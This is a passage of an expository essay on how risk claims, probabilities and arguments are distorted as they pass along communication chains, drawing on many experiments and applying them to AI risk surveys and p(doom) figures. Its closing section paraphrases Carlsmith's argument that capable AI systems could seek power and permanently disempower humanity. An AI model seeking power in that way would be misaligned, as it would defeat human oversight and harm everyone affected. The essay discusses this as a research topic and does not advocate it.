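This happens because each teller's belief depends only on the message from the teller before, so the sequence is a Markov chain. In the example, a believer in safety has a 9.4 percent chance of being followed by a believer in danger, and the reverse switch has a 37.4 percent chance. The long-run share of believers in danger is the first rate divided by the sum of the two, 9.4/46.8, or 20 percent. Griffiths and Kalish prove that the long-run shares equal the prior for any set of beliefs and any amount of information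 per message. Clearer messages make the chain take longer to reach the prior.

The proof requires all the tellers to have the same prior and the same way of speaking. Each must learn only from one predecessor. It must also be possible to get from any belief to any other, because a chain that reached a belief nobody ever abandons would stay there.

The assumption about sampling also matters a great deal. Suppose tellers always adopt the more probable belief. In the example, they would believe whatever they heard, since 69 percent is more than half. Errors would turn "dangerous" into "safe" as often as the reverse, and the chain would spend half its time on "dangerous", well above the prior of 20 percent. If messages came out wrong 30 percent of the time, hearing "dangerous" would raise the probability only to 37 percent. Every teller would choose "safe" regardless of the message, and the warning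 would be lost at the first retelling. Griffiths and Kalish show that, for such learners, the outcome depends on the prior and on how much information gets through. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* describes a related effect, in which a weak bias in learners is enough to make some feature of language almost universal. A group only mildly skeptical of a warning could likewise end up never repeating it.

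Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, applied this theory to Bartlett's method. For quantities such as length or loudness, each reproduction is a compromise:

reproduction = (1 − λ) × prior average + λ × message received + random error

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It is higher when people perceive the material clearly and lower when they are confident in their prior.

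The same formula can illustrate how a probability might change as it is retold. Suppose someone claims that a disaster has a 50 percent chance of happening, and everyone in the chain thinks the chance is 5 percent. Each teller keeps 45 percent of the gap between the figure they hear and their own, and passes on the resulting belief. Ignoring random error, the first teller passes on about 25 percent, the second 14 percent and the third 9 percent. If the original claim is 5 percent and the tellers believe 50 percent, the figure becomes 30, then 41, then 46 percent. Under this rule, retelling could make an argument about AI risk more or less alarming, depending on what the tellers already believe.

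Xu and Griffiths tested the theory with drawings of fish. They trained two groups of students to recognize fish from a farm. The farm's fish averaged 3.66 centimeters wide for one group and 4.72 for the other. Each student then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted a second fish to match it from memory, and the next student in the group worked from those adjusted widths. Both groups began with the same range of widths. After 18 students, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 centimeters, so the group trained on wider fish ended with wider fish. At each step, the widths moved about a third of the remaining distance toward the point where the chain would settle.

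However, both averages were well below those in the training. Xu and Griffiths suggest that the students already expected fish to be narrower, and in a further experiment, chains made by untrained students settled at about 3.54 centimeters. This helps to explain the result for the group trained on wide fish. But the other group's average fell from 3.66 to 3.20, past 3.54, so something else must also have pulled the widths down. Kalish (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, reports that people who learned mathematical functions from one another also drifted toward their existing biases. These experiments are good evidence that chains move toward priors when the material is neutral, but they don't show whether the same pull would overcome a preference for bad news.

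### Tellers who disagree or can check

People who talk about a risk rarely all start with the same opinion. *When Extremists Win* (Navarro, Perfors and colleagues, 2018) points out that a chain's outcome reveals the tellers' priors when they all share them, but that it is often unreasonable to assume they do. When priors differ, the formula from Xu and Griffiths implies that the more confident tellers can largely determine the message. Suppose half the tellers are sure the chance of disaster is 5 percent and keep only 20 percent of the gap between that figure and the one they hear, while the other half vaguely think it is 50 percent and keep 80 percent of the gap. If the two kinds of teller alternate, the message ends up moving between about 7 and 16 percent, below the average prior of 27.5 percent.

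A chain can also move away from its members' prior beliefs if they learn something from the world directly. In the simulations in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025), each learner makes one observation as well as receiving a message. The learners' accuracy after 20 generations depended on how much they could communicate, but wasn't simply proportional to it. This may be a reasonable model for messages about a food that people can try themselves, but they can't observe a disaster that hasn't happened yet.

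Hearing from several chains may also help. In *Learning through the Grapevine*, Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2019) analyze long chains in which messages change at random or fail to arrive. They find that a listener who hears from more than a certain number of chains can recover the truth completely, while a listener who hears from fewer learns nothing.

### Evidence from tellers' opinions

In the triclosan experiment, Moussaïd and his co-authors compared the negative and positive sentences each speaker passed on with those the speaker had received. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to favor the negative sentences, but the correlation was 0.25, so opinions accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in how people altered the message. Participants gave these opinions after their conversations, and spending several minutes describing the chemical's dangers may have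 led some of them to rate it as more dangerous. The correlation is therefore not a clean test of how prior beliefs affect retelling.

Popovic and colleagues asked people how concerned they were about triclosan before they read the articles. This initial concern had a similar correlation, 0.287, with the signal of the messages they later wrote. On average, a person who began 50 points more concerned on the 100-point scale wrote a message with a signal about 0.15 higher. This is better evidence that prior beliefs matter, because the articles could not have affected concern measured before people read them.

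The participants were also fairly unworried at the start, with an average concern of 30 out of 100. A general preference for bad news should have made their messages more negative than the articles, while their prior beliefs should have made the messages less negative. Signal fell from 0.81 in the articles to about 0.77 in the control group's messages, which favors the explanation based on prior beliefs. However, writers trying to be fair to both sides would also have produced messages that were more balanced than this one-sided set of articles.

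The change was small. After reading the articles, the control group's concern was about 50 out of 100. If people had passed on their own updated beliefs, as in the example of the 50 percent claim, the signal of their messages would have been about 0.5. Instead, their messages kept more than 90 percent of the gap between their initial opinion and the articles. At that rate, the 50 percent claim would still be at about 40 percent after three tellers and would take about 30 tellers to fall to 9 percent. This calculation is rough because it treats concern and signal as the same scale, but it suggests that people asked to inform somebody mostly report what they have read. A single retelling can't show whether such small changes add up.

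Their main purpose was to study stress. Before the reading task, half of the participants gave a speech in a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of two interviewers. The stressed participants' concern about triclosan then rose by only 11 points, compared with 23 in the control group, and their estimated influence factor was 0.23 instead of 0.43. Negative statements made up 37 percent of their messages, against 43 percent in the control group. They had reported slightly more concern than the control group before reading (33 against 26 points, not a significant difference), so their initial opinions don't explain why they wrote less alarming messages. How alarming a retelling is apparently also depends on how much the new information influences the teller.

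Because Popovic and her co-authors assigned people to the two groups at random, this is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations. But they manipulated stress rather than anyone's prior beliefs, and the stress had nothing to do with triclosan. They suggest that people might pay more attention to bad news if the risk itself caused the stress, as in an epidemic. People who felt more stressed at the start of the session wrote more negative messages, which is another reason not to conclude that stress always calms people down.

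Jagiello and Hills provide the most direct comparison of the two explanations. They used a regression to predict the proportion of negative statements in each message from the proportion in the message that the teller had received, the teller's initial rating of the risk and the teller's knowledge of the subject. With every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, the result was:

negativity passed on = 0.381 + 0.565 × negativity received + 0.188 × initial risk rating − 0.362 × knowledge

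According to this equation, a teller who knows nothing about the subject and thinks it completely harmless will turn a balanced message into one that is 66 percent negative. A teller who also knows nothing but thinks the subject extremely dangerous will pass on one that is 85 percent negative. Prior beliefs make a difference, but even a teller with no initial worry tilts the message toward danger. Knowledge counteracts the tilt. If the unworried teller scored 0.4 for knowledge, roughly the bottom of the best-informed third of participants, the message would be about 52 percent negative.

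Participants' mean concern was 0.48 for nuclear energy and 0.36 for food additives, yet most of their evaluative statements about both were negative. This also suggests that the balanced articles didn't become so negative through a pull toward what participants already believed, unless modest concern normally goes with a mostly negative message.

The equation is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. Like the experiment's other tests, it treats messages from the same chain as independent, and a teller with no worry and no knowledge is an extreme case. The effect of the initial risk rating was not significant for either topic alone, but it was similar in size for both (0.154 and 0.143), so the smaller samples may explain the lack of significance. The equation also does not fit the triclosan articles. Assuming no knowledge of triclosan, it predicts a signal of about 0.89 for the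 control group in the experiment by Popovic and her co-authors, but the actual figure was 0.77.

So fairly unworried people made balanced articles more negative and very negative articles slightly less so. Both results would make sense if people tend to settle on a moderately negative message about a possible hazard, and their own opinions make it somewhat more or less negative. But the experiments used different topics and instructions, and neither put worried and unworried people into separate chains and gave them the same message.

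## What happens to probabilities and expressions of doubt?

The share of negative statements in a message doesn't show how likely the speaker said the danger was. Numbers seldom lasted long in Bartlett's chains. A probability can also change without disappearing, because tellers often put it into words and the next person has to guess what number the words stood for.

### From a number to a word and back

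People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but receiving it in numbers. Erev and Cohen (1990), in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*, called this the preference paradox, and other researchers have found the same pattern. Words take less effort to choose, and a speaker who said only that something was "likely" is hard to prove wrong. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, adds that people avoid exact figures because they can suggest more precision than the speaker has.

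The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, tries to avoid the problem by defining its probability terms. On its scale, "unlikely" means a probability below 33 percent and "very likely" means one above 90 percent. Budescu and his colleagues showed eight sentences from the panel's reports to people in 25 samples, in 17 languages, and collected almost 11,000 responses. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. The estimates were closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the term.

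Better definitions solve only part of the problem. The researchers drew up a new scale from the meanings Americans gave the same words in daily use, and checked it against British and Australian responses. About 40 percent of the estimates fitted the new scale, compared with 26 percent for the panel's.

A probability may change when one teller turns the number into a word and the next turns the word back into a number. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues asked 481 British participants what probability a climate forecast conveyed. The average answer was 24 percent among those who saw "unlikely" and 19 percent among those who saw "there is a small possibility". A teller could reasonably use either phrase for a chance of 5 percent or 30 percent.

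| Original number | Teller's phrase | Average number the next person understands |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | "unlikely" | 24% |
| 5% | "a small possibility" | 19% |
| 30% | "unlikely" | 24% |
| 30% | "a small possibility" | 19% |

The 5 percent chance becomes four or five times as large, while the 30 percent chance shrinks. Without the number, the listener cannot tell which of the two it was. Individual readings of "unlikely" also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so readings of 7 percent and 41 percent are both about one standard deviation from the average. A listener who understood 7 percent might tell the next person that the event is very unlikely, while one who understood 41 percent might say that it could well happen.

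The two phrases also point in different directions, which the averages don't show. Teigen (2025) calls this directionality in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, a lecture on his career. "A chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the event happening, while "doubtful" and "uncertain" draw attention to it not happening. To find out which way a phrase points, he and the psychologist Wibecke Brun asked people to complete sentences such as "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because ...". When Juanchich and her co-authors used a similar test, 97 percent of participants chose a reason against the event after "unlikely", but only 20 percent did after "there is a small possibility". If a teller turns a 5 percent risk from AI into "a catastrophe is unlikely", the next person may start thinking of reasons why it won't happen, whereas "there's a small possibility of catastrophe"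 may lead them to think of reasons why it could.

Directionality can even matter more than the size of the probability when people judge a forecast. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was possible that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was not quite certain. Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price did reach $20, and two thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

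People may not mention probability at all in ordinary talk about danger. Teigen and his colleagues found that people explaining why an activity was risky always mentioned how bad the outcome could be, but mentioned its probability or frequency in fewer than 15 percent of cases. They preferred the word "can", as in "you can fall and be killed". In another experiment, people saw how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted and completed the sentence "The battery can last for ... hours". They tended to choose extreme values that few batteries had reached. If people treat risks in the same way, they could turn a forecast with a wide range of outcomes into a statement about the worst one, without saying how improbable it was.

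### Chains that follow a probability

Most of this evidence comes from single steps, but a few researchers have tracked numbers or probabilities along whole chains. *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains* (Harris, Kau and Liefgreen, 2024) reports four studies with five to seven stages. At each stage, participants took an answer from the previous stage and translated it from a phrase into a number or from a number into a phrase. The probabilities generally rose along the chain.

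The probabilities rose for severe events, non-severe events and good events, so a preference for bad news cannot explain the increase. Harris and colleagues suggest that mentioning an event usually draws attention to the possibility that it will happen, which makes it seem more probable. If so, retelling would inflate claims that AI will cure most diseases as well as claims that it will cause a disaster.

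Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) reported a somewhat different result on a conference poster. Their 204 participants filled four positions in a chain and passed on statements from official documents about politics, the environment, public health and the economy. One statement, for example, gave a missile system a 75 percent chance of being operational within three years. The original probability was either 25 or 75 percent, and the researchers expressed it as a word, a number, a range or a combination of these. Participants distorted words most often and pure numbers least often. Only messages that used words alone became more distorted as they moved down the chain.

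The low probabilities drifted up toward the middle, while the high ones fell slightly, though not by a statistically significant amount. A general tendency to escalate should have pushed up the 75 percent claims too. The two experiments may disagree about high probabilities because Harris and his co-authors made every participant translate between formats, whereas a teller in the other experiment could repeat "75 percent". Both experiments suggest that a small probability is likely to grow if tellers keep putting it into words. Most estimates of catastrophic risk are small probabilities, so this finding matters more for them than the disagreement about high ones.

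People can also repeat numbers correctly but change what they mean. Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019) describes experiments by Coronel, Poulsen and Sweitzer in which people read that the number of Mexican immigrants in the United States had fallen from 12.8 million to 11.7 million between 2007 and 2014. Many people believed that it had risen. Some participants remembered both figures exactly but swapped them. In chains of three people who wrote the figures down from memory, the average reported rise grew from 0.9 million for the first person to 4.6 million by the end. This fits the pull toward prior beliefs, although the researchers pre-tested which beliefs were common and did not measure what each participant believed. A few extreme answers could also have raised the average, so the typical error may have been smaller.

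### Losing the speaker's doubts

A forecast often comes with a sign of how far to trust it, such as "I'm only guessing" or "this is based on thirty years of data". *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) tested whether such signs survive a single retelling. In the study, 540 Americans listened to recorded forecasts about house prices and a retailer's revenue, then passed them on in voice messages. The forecasts predicted either a rise or a fall, and the speaker came across as either reliable or unreliable. Another 1,510 people heard the originals or the retellings and said what they believed.

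Retelling weakened the effect of a forecast's direction on listeners' beliefs about it by about 34 percent. It shrank the gap in perceived reliability between reliable and unreliable forecasts by about 90 percent, with unreliable forecasts seeming more reliable and reliable ones less so, by similar amounts. A wild guess therefore gains credibility when information about reliability is lost, while a careful estimate loses credibility because listeners no longer hear the reasons to trust it.

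The tellers apparently left out the forecast's reliability because it didn't come to mind while they were speaking. Lack of room doesn't explain the omission, because even among retellings of 200 to 300 words, which were longer than the originals, the coders unanimously found a statement about reliability in only about 20 percent. The tellers also remembered how reliable the forecast was when the researchers asked, and they rated this information about as important to pass on as the forecast itself. When the researchers put a reminder on the recording screen, information about reliability survived about as well as the rest of the message.

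Tellers often left out the speaker's confidence level even when it was given as a number. In a further experiment, the speakers predicted, for example, an 8 percent fall in revenue and said they were either 10 percent or more than 90 percent confident. About 45 percent of tellers passed on the size of the change, but only 25 percent passed on the confidence level. Graeber and colleagues see the same kind of loss in the 2002 US intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons, whose executive summary left out several qualifiers from the full report.

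### "Half of AI researchers"

One of the most widely repeated figures about AI risk comes from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers about the future of AI, run by the research project AI Impacts. In a popular retelling, half of AI researchers think there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction. How accurate this is depends on which survey question the speaker means.

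Manifold's prediction-market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* quotes the broadest question. Respondents had to assume that "HLMI", or high-level machine intelligence, would exist at some point. HLMI is roughly AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

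AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports a median answer of 5 percent for "extremely bad", a category in which extinction was only an example. A quarter of respondents said 0, and 48 percent said 10 percent or more. Since the median was 5 percent, at least half said 5 percent or less. "Half of AI researchers put the risk at 5 percent or below" would therefore be as fair a summary as "Nearly half put the risk at 10 percent or more", and a much less alarming one.

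A small change in the answers could have moved the median a lot, because hardly anyone can have answered between 5 and 10 percent. If a little over 2 percent of respondents had said 10 percent instead of 5, the median would have doubled. AI Impacts also notes that another survey asked a similar question and found a median of 2 percent.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* describes two other, more specific questions from 2022, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent for one and 10 percent for the other. At least half of the people who answered the question with the higher median therefore gave 10 percent or more, so the popular version is nearly right for that question. But it leaves out disempowerment, which people could survive, and the question with the lower median. It also attributes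 the answers to "AI researchers" in general rather than to the people who answered that one question.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to objections about who answered which questions. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of the extinction question, so only part of the sample answered each one. But the *FAQ* points out that everyone who completed the survey was also asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, and that the different versions gave similar results. In the 2023 survey, all three versions of the extinction question had medians of 5 or 10 percent. These replies are a good answer to the suspicion that the concern came from one oddly worded question, but "half" and "10 percent" still do not accurately summarize every version.

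People can also misread the figures in a way that makes the risk seem smaller. AI Impacts warns that a median of 5 percent does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a terrible outcome. Someone who makes that mistake would conclude that a few researchers are pessimists and the rest see no danger, when the typical researcher sees a modest risk.

The surveyors did some of the shortening themselves. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) labels one of its results "Explicit P(doom)=5-10%". People who see that label repeated without the rest of the page can't tell that it combines the medians of two questions, or what the respondents were supposed to count as doom.

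### Quoting somebody's p(doom)

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will lead to a catastrophe. People use it for extinction, permanent loss of human control or any extremely bad future, and they may or may not assume that very capable AI will be built. Somebody who asks "What's your p(doom)?" is asking only for a number. Graeber and his co-authors found that people in everyday British conversations almost never explicitly asked how reliable information was, and a listener who hears only a number has even less reason to ask about definitions.

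Take an invented example. A researcher says: "If companies build AI that outperforms people at everything by 2050, I'd guess there's a 20 percent chance that it leads to extinction or a permanent loss of human control." She thinks there is a 60 percent chance that they will build it by then, and that half of these disasters would leave nobody alive. Her probability of either disaster from AI built by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, and her probability of extinction is 6 percent. A journalist reports that her p(doom) is 20 percent, and a reader tells a friend that she thinks there is a one in five chance that AI will kill everyone. The number has survived perfectly, but it is now more than three times her estimate for that event. (Her estimate of extinction at any time could still be higher than 6 percent, since companies might build such AI after 2050.)

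Leaving out the time span can have the opposite effect. Suppose another researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 percent over the next ten years, and at 3 percent for each later decade if none has happened by then. Over a century, this comes to 1 − 0.97<sup>10</sup>, or about 26 percent. If a newspaper quotes the two researchers as having p(doom)s of 20 percent and 3 percent, the second will seem much less worried than the first, even though he thinks the chance of catastrophe within a century is about 26 percent.

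## Do conclusions survive after the reasons for them are lost?

A figure such as "20 percent" can spread without the reasoning that produced it, and so can a conclusion. Conclusions may generally outlast their premises because they are short and seem to be the point of the message. If so, an argument could quickly lose its support as people retell it.

Suppose an argument has five premises, and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving a retelling, independently of the others. All five survive one retelling 33 percent of the time (0.8<sup>5</sup>) and three retellings 3.5 percent of the time (0.8<sup>15</sup>). If the conclusion has a 95 percent chance of surviving each retelling, it survives three retellings 86 percent of the time. By then the average message contains two or three of the premises, so it still looks like an argument but no longer establishes its conclusion. Conclusions without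 any premises become common later. After ten retellings, 57 percent of messages have no premises left, while 60 percent still have the conclusion.

These survival rates are invented, and the premises probably don't survive independently of one another. A teller may keep all five after following the argument, or drop all five out of boredom. If the premises always survived or disappeared together, still with an 80 percent chance of surviving each retelling, all five would last three retellings 51 percent of the time instead of 3.5 percent.

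### Medical findings in 64 characters

Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, tested how well conclusions survive compared with other information. They took 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters each from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, on vaccination, breast cancer, heart disease and nutrition. One online worker cut the abstract to about 1,000 characters, the next cut that version to 500, and later workers cut it to 250, 125 and then 64 characters, or roughly ten words. Each abstract went through eight such chains.

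The experiment also had the direct-summary control that Jagiello and Hills's study lacked. For every length, other workers wrote eight summaries directly from the original abstract, which separates the effect of retelling from the effect of shortening.

Further workers judged whether each version captured a fact from the abstract fully, captured it partly, left it out or contradicted it. Conclusions suffered most from retelling. They were correct about 25 percentage points less often in the chains than in direct summaries of the same length. (The detailed results say only that the gap was more than 15 points for conclusions preserved in full.)

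This seems to contradict the idea that conclusions outlast everything else, but a conclusion can survive without surviving correctly. Workers judged around nine facts per abstract, one of which was the conclusion, so conclusions made up roughly a tenth of the facts. Their share was very different among the facts that survived, disappeared or changed in the 64-character versions:

| What happened to the fact | Conclusions as a share of such facts, chains | Conclusions as a share of such facts, direct summaries |
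|---|---|---|
| Preserved in full | 4% | 13% |
| Preserved in part | 24% | 38% |
| Left out | 6% | 2% |
| Contradicted | 59% | 82% |

In the chains, only 6 percent of the omitted facts were conclusions, so tellers dropped conclusions less readily than other facts. But conclusions made up an even smaller share of the facts that survived intact, and they made up most of the facts that were contradicted. Shortening alone can reverse a finding, because the direct summaries also contradicted some conclusions. They did so less often than the chains, but conclusions again made up most of the contradictions.

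One abstract reported that coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but that the association reversed once the researchers allowed for smoking and other differences. The qualification became harder to make out as the retellings in one chain got shorter, and the last version contradicted the study's conclusion. Losing the reason led to losing the conclusion, because without the adjustment for smoking the figures point the other way.

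Conclusions about AI risk also often have several parts, such as a main claim, a probability and a date. Suppose that in each retelling the claim has a 95 percent chance of surviving and the probability and date each have an 80 percent chance, independently. After three retellings, the claim survives 86 percent of the time, but all three parts survive only 22 percent of the time.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked key phrases, such as "coffee" and "mortality". The longer a phrase had lasted in a chain, the more likely it was to survive the next step, whereas facts became less likely to survive. A message late in a chain may therefore still mention coffee and mortality but make a wrong claim about them.

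Retelling sometimes helped. When a worker received the best of the eight summaries from the previous stage, the next version preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as a direct summary did. A clear 500-character text may be easier to condense than an abstract full of jargon. But these chains still preserved conclusions less well than direct summaries, and picking the best summaries afterward gives the chains an advantage that ordinary retelling lacks.

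### Arguments that people can rebuild

Workers who knew more about a medical topic lost fewer facts when they summarized the original abstract, but not significantly fewer when they summarized somebody else's version. They couldn't restore a sample size that an earlier teller had dropped. The next person can restore a missing step in an argument, though, if they can work out what it was.

Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, tested this with a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people answer that nobody can tell, because the puzzle doesn't give Linda's marital status. The correct answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at unmarried John, and if she isn't, married Paul is looking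 at her.

The researchers gave people a complete argument for the correct answer, asked them to write their own, and showed some of the results to the next group. Over eight generations, the arguments became no less convincing. People who changed their minds were just as likely throughout to write a complete argument, and they often reworded it heavily or explained the reasoning more fully than the version they had read.

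In another experiment, some people saw an incomplete argument, such as a remark that Linda's marital status made no difference. It convinced 22 percent of those who had started with the wrong answer, compared with 50 percent for a complete argument. But 18 of the 26 people it convinced then wrote out the whole argument, so they had understood why the answer was right and could supply the missing steps.

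These chains had help that ordinary ones don't get. At each generation, the researchers passed on only complete arguments by people who had changed their minds, and discarded everything else. In the further experiment, about 33 percent of people who began with the wrong answer and saw a complete argument went on to write one. Without the selection, a complete argument would get through three such people in a row only about 3.5 percent of the time, which happens to be the figure for the five premises above. (This leaves out incomplete arguments that somebody later repairs.)

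Claidière and colleagues also simulated a population in which 10 percent of each generation find the correct argument for themselves and everyone else hears one argument from the previous generation. The correct argument spreads to more than half the population only if about nine in ten of the people who hear it are convinced and can repeat it. If only 33 percent are convinced and can repeat it, it levels off at about 14 percent of the population, hardly more than the 10 percent who find it for themselves. If everyone hears three arguments instead of one, it levels off at about 29 percent.

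These arguments lasted, whereas Bartlett's shrank to almost nothing. To explain the difference, Claidière and his co-authors point out that Bartlett's were fairly long and of little interest to his subjects, who had to remember them rather than persuade anybody. The puzzle also contained all its premises, so nobody had to take anything on trust. A listener who hears half of an AI risk argument might work out that companies have strong reasons to build capable systems, but can't work out by reasoning alone how well current safety methods work.

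### When the reason is somebody's word

Much of what people believe about technology rests on trust in somebody who knows more. In another experiment with the puzzle, Claidière and his co-authors simply told people the correct answer. Of those who had been wrong, 39 percent (22 people) accepted it. Only 7 of the 22 then gave a complete argument for the answer, and some made up faulty arguments. None of them mentioned that the researchers had told them, although this kind of reason seems easy to pass on, since the teller only has to name the source.

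Some of the same researchers later used a task with no good argument to find. People in the United States and Japan judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, then saw answers they believed came from earlier participants and learned who was right. On the tenth pair, most people were wrong at first. In nearly all conditions, a majority of them switched to the answer of the source that had proved reliable. They then wrote an argument for the next participant, with a bonus at stake.

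The obvious argument was that the source had been right before. But of the six combinations of country and type of reliable source, there was only one in which most people mentioned the source, and there 57 percent did. Some people instead described features of the lines, although the same lines had given them the opposite impression moments earlier. They can't have forgotten the source so soon, so perhaps they wanted credit for the answer. Even when other participants read a clear account of the source's record, fewer of them changed their minds than people who had seen the record for themselves.

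People who do mention a source often make it sound closer than it was. In *It happened to a friend of a friend*, Altay, Claidière and Mercier (2020) recruited 1,824 people for a series of experiments on alarming rumors about a serial killer, an escaped bear, infected milk and contaminated water. In one scenario, a childhood friend says there is a serial killer in town and adds, "A friend, whose father is a cop investigating the case, told me." To pass this on accurately, a participant would have to attribute it to the father of a friend's friend.

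Hardly anyone did. In the largest experiment, 70 percent of the participants who mentioned a credible source, such as the policeman, placed it two links away, regardless of the true distance. Of those who mentioned no credible source, 74 percent attributed the rumor to a single person, turning "a friend of a friend" into "a friend". The researchers call this source shortening. One participant heard about infected milk from a friend of a friend, then warned someone that a friend of a friend had caught *E. coli*.

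Participants left out the credible source in 36.5 percent of retellings and invented one only 3.1 percent of the time when there had been none. At that rate of loss, about a quarter of rumors would still have their original credible source after three retellings. When Altay and colleagues simulated longer chains, about 80 percent of rumors ended up with one unremarkable source, such as "a friend", but credible sources lasted if everyone heard the rumor from at least three people. Losses in ordinary conversation could be higher than in the experiment, because an imaginary friend asked participants how they knew, and the analysis excluded people who still named no source.

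A shorter chain also makes a rumor more believable. On a seven-point scale, people rated the plausibility of rumors from a credible friend of a friend at 4.11, and at 3.33 when the credible source was one link further away. A replication found a smaller difference in the same direction. So when a teller leaves out a link, the next listener will tend to find the rumor slightly more believable than they should.

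### Counting one origin several times

Once a claim's sources are lost, a listener can't easily tell whether several people reached the same conclusion independently or are repeating one person. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true, and thinks a friend is three times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the chance to 25 percent. Three independent reports raise it to 75 percent, because each multiplies the odds by three. But if three friends heard the claim on the same podcast and did nothing to check it, the second and third reports add no evidence, and the chance should stay at 25 percent.

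Someone who says "a friend told me" leaves out the podcast where the friend heard the claim. If the premises had survived, they might have revealed the shared source, since three people who give the same unusual reasons probably got them from the same place. Chains also diverge, as the triclosan chains did, so three versions of one message may seem unrelated. Someone who hears about a single survey of AI researchers from a newspaper, a colleague and a video could therefore mistake it for three separate findings.

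Even people who know that several reports share one source often fail to allow for it. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had 240 Americans read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read a pessimistic article and four optimistic ones that cited four different experts. They were 15 points more confident of improvement, on a 100-point scale, than a group that read one article on each side. In a third group, the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert, and confidence was still 13 points higher than in the group that read one article on each side. Readers in the third group were good at recognizing which experts the articles had cited, so poor memory doesn't explain the result.

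In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable than articles with one shared source. Among these people, articles with separate sources raised confidence by 20 points and articles with a shared source raised it by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

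Some of this confidence may be reasonable. Four journalists who quote the same economist may each have decided that the economist is reliable. Yousif and colleagues replaced the journalists with students, who lacked the expertise to check the claims, and got much the same result. Readers could still have assumed that the students chose the most persuasive source. Clearer information about the sources seems to help. In related experiments described in UNSW Sydney's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022), participants found separate sources more convincing than a shared one when it was clear how the sources were related, but they didn't completely discount the shared one.

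People did much better when the claim was that a bear had been on a school campus. Four articles that relied on one witness raised confidence by only 4 points, compared with 23 points for four witnesses. Readers apparently understand that repeating what one person saw adds no evidence. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is more like the economic forecast than the bear sighting, because nobody can observe the event being predicted.

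Weaver et al. (2007) found that when one person repeats an opinion, listeners come to think that more people share it, possibly because they misremember some of the repetitions as coming from others. A single speaker might then seem like a group, even without a chain of retellings.

### Carlsmith's argument in one sentence

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is a good test case because it states its premises separately and gives each a probability. It concerns highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. The table paraphrases its six premises and gives an example objection to each.

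| Premise | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems. | The technology is much further away. |
| There will be strong incentives to build them. | Simpler tools will do the same work. |
| It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using. | Better training will make safe systems just as easy to build. |
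| Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage. | Tests will expose them before release. |
| Some of this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses power. | People will respond to early failures and regain control. |
| This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe. | People could still live well without being in charge. |

Suppose a reader gives each of the six premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The conclusion then has a probability of about 26 percent (0.8<sup>6</sup>). If an objection persuades the reader to cut the third premise to 20 percent, the conclusion falls to about 7 percent. The reader can see what the objection changed and by how much.

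Even a careful restatement can change which objections apply. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with its own claims and notes that the two sets are closely related but not identical. It replaces "by 2070" with "in the not-too-distant future", which is harder to prove wrong. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be harder to build than unsafe ones, while the matching claim is that some capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Showing that safe systems are just as easy to build would refute Carlsmith's premise, but the restated claim could still be true because some developers might build unsafe systems anyway.

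Suppose a teller reduces the argument to "An expert says AI will seek power and wipe us out." The sentence keeps the power-seeking and the disaster, but turns a loss of power into extinction and a probability into a certainty. It omits the date, the commercial incentives, the difficulty of building safe systems and the steps by which damage becomes permanent. All six objections still bear on whether the conclusion is true, but the listener no longer knows which premise each one challenges. An engineer might answer the fourth premise by explaining that companies now catch dangerous behavior before release, but a listener who never heard that premise may not see why this should make them less worried. The listener can still call the idea far-fetched or question the expert's motives, but neither response identifies a mistake in the argument.

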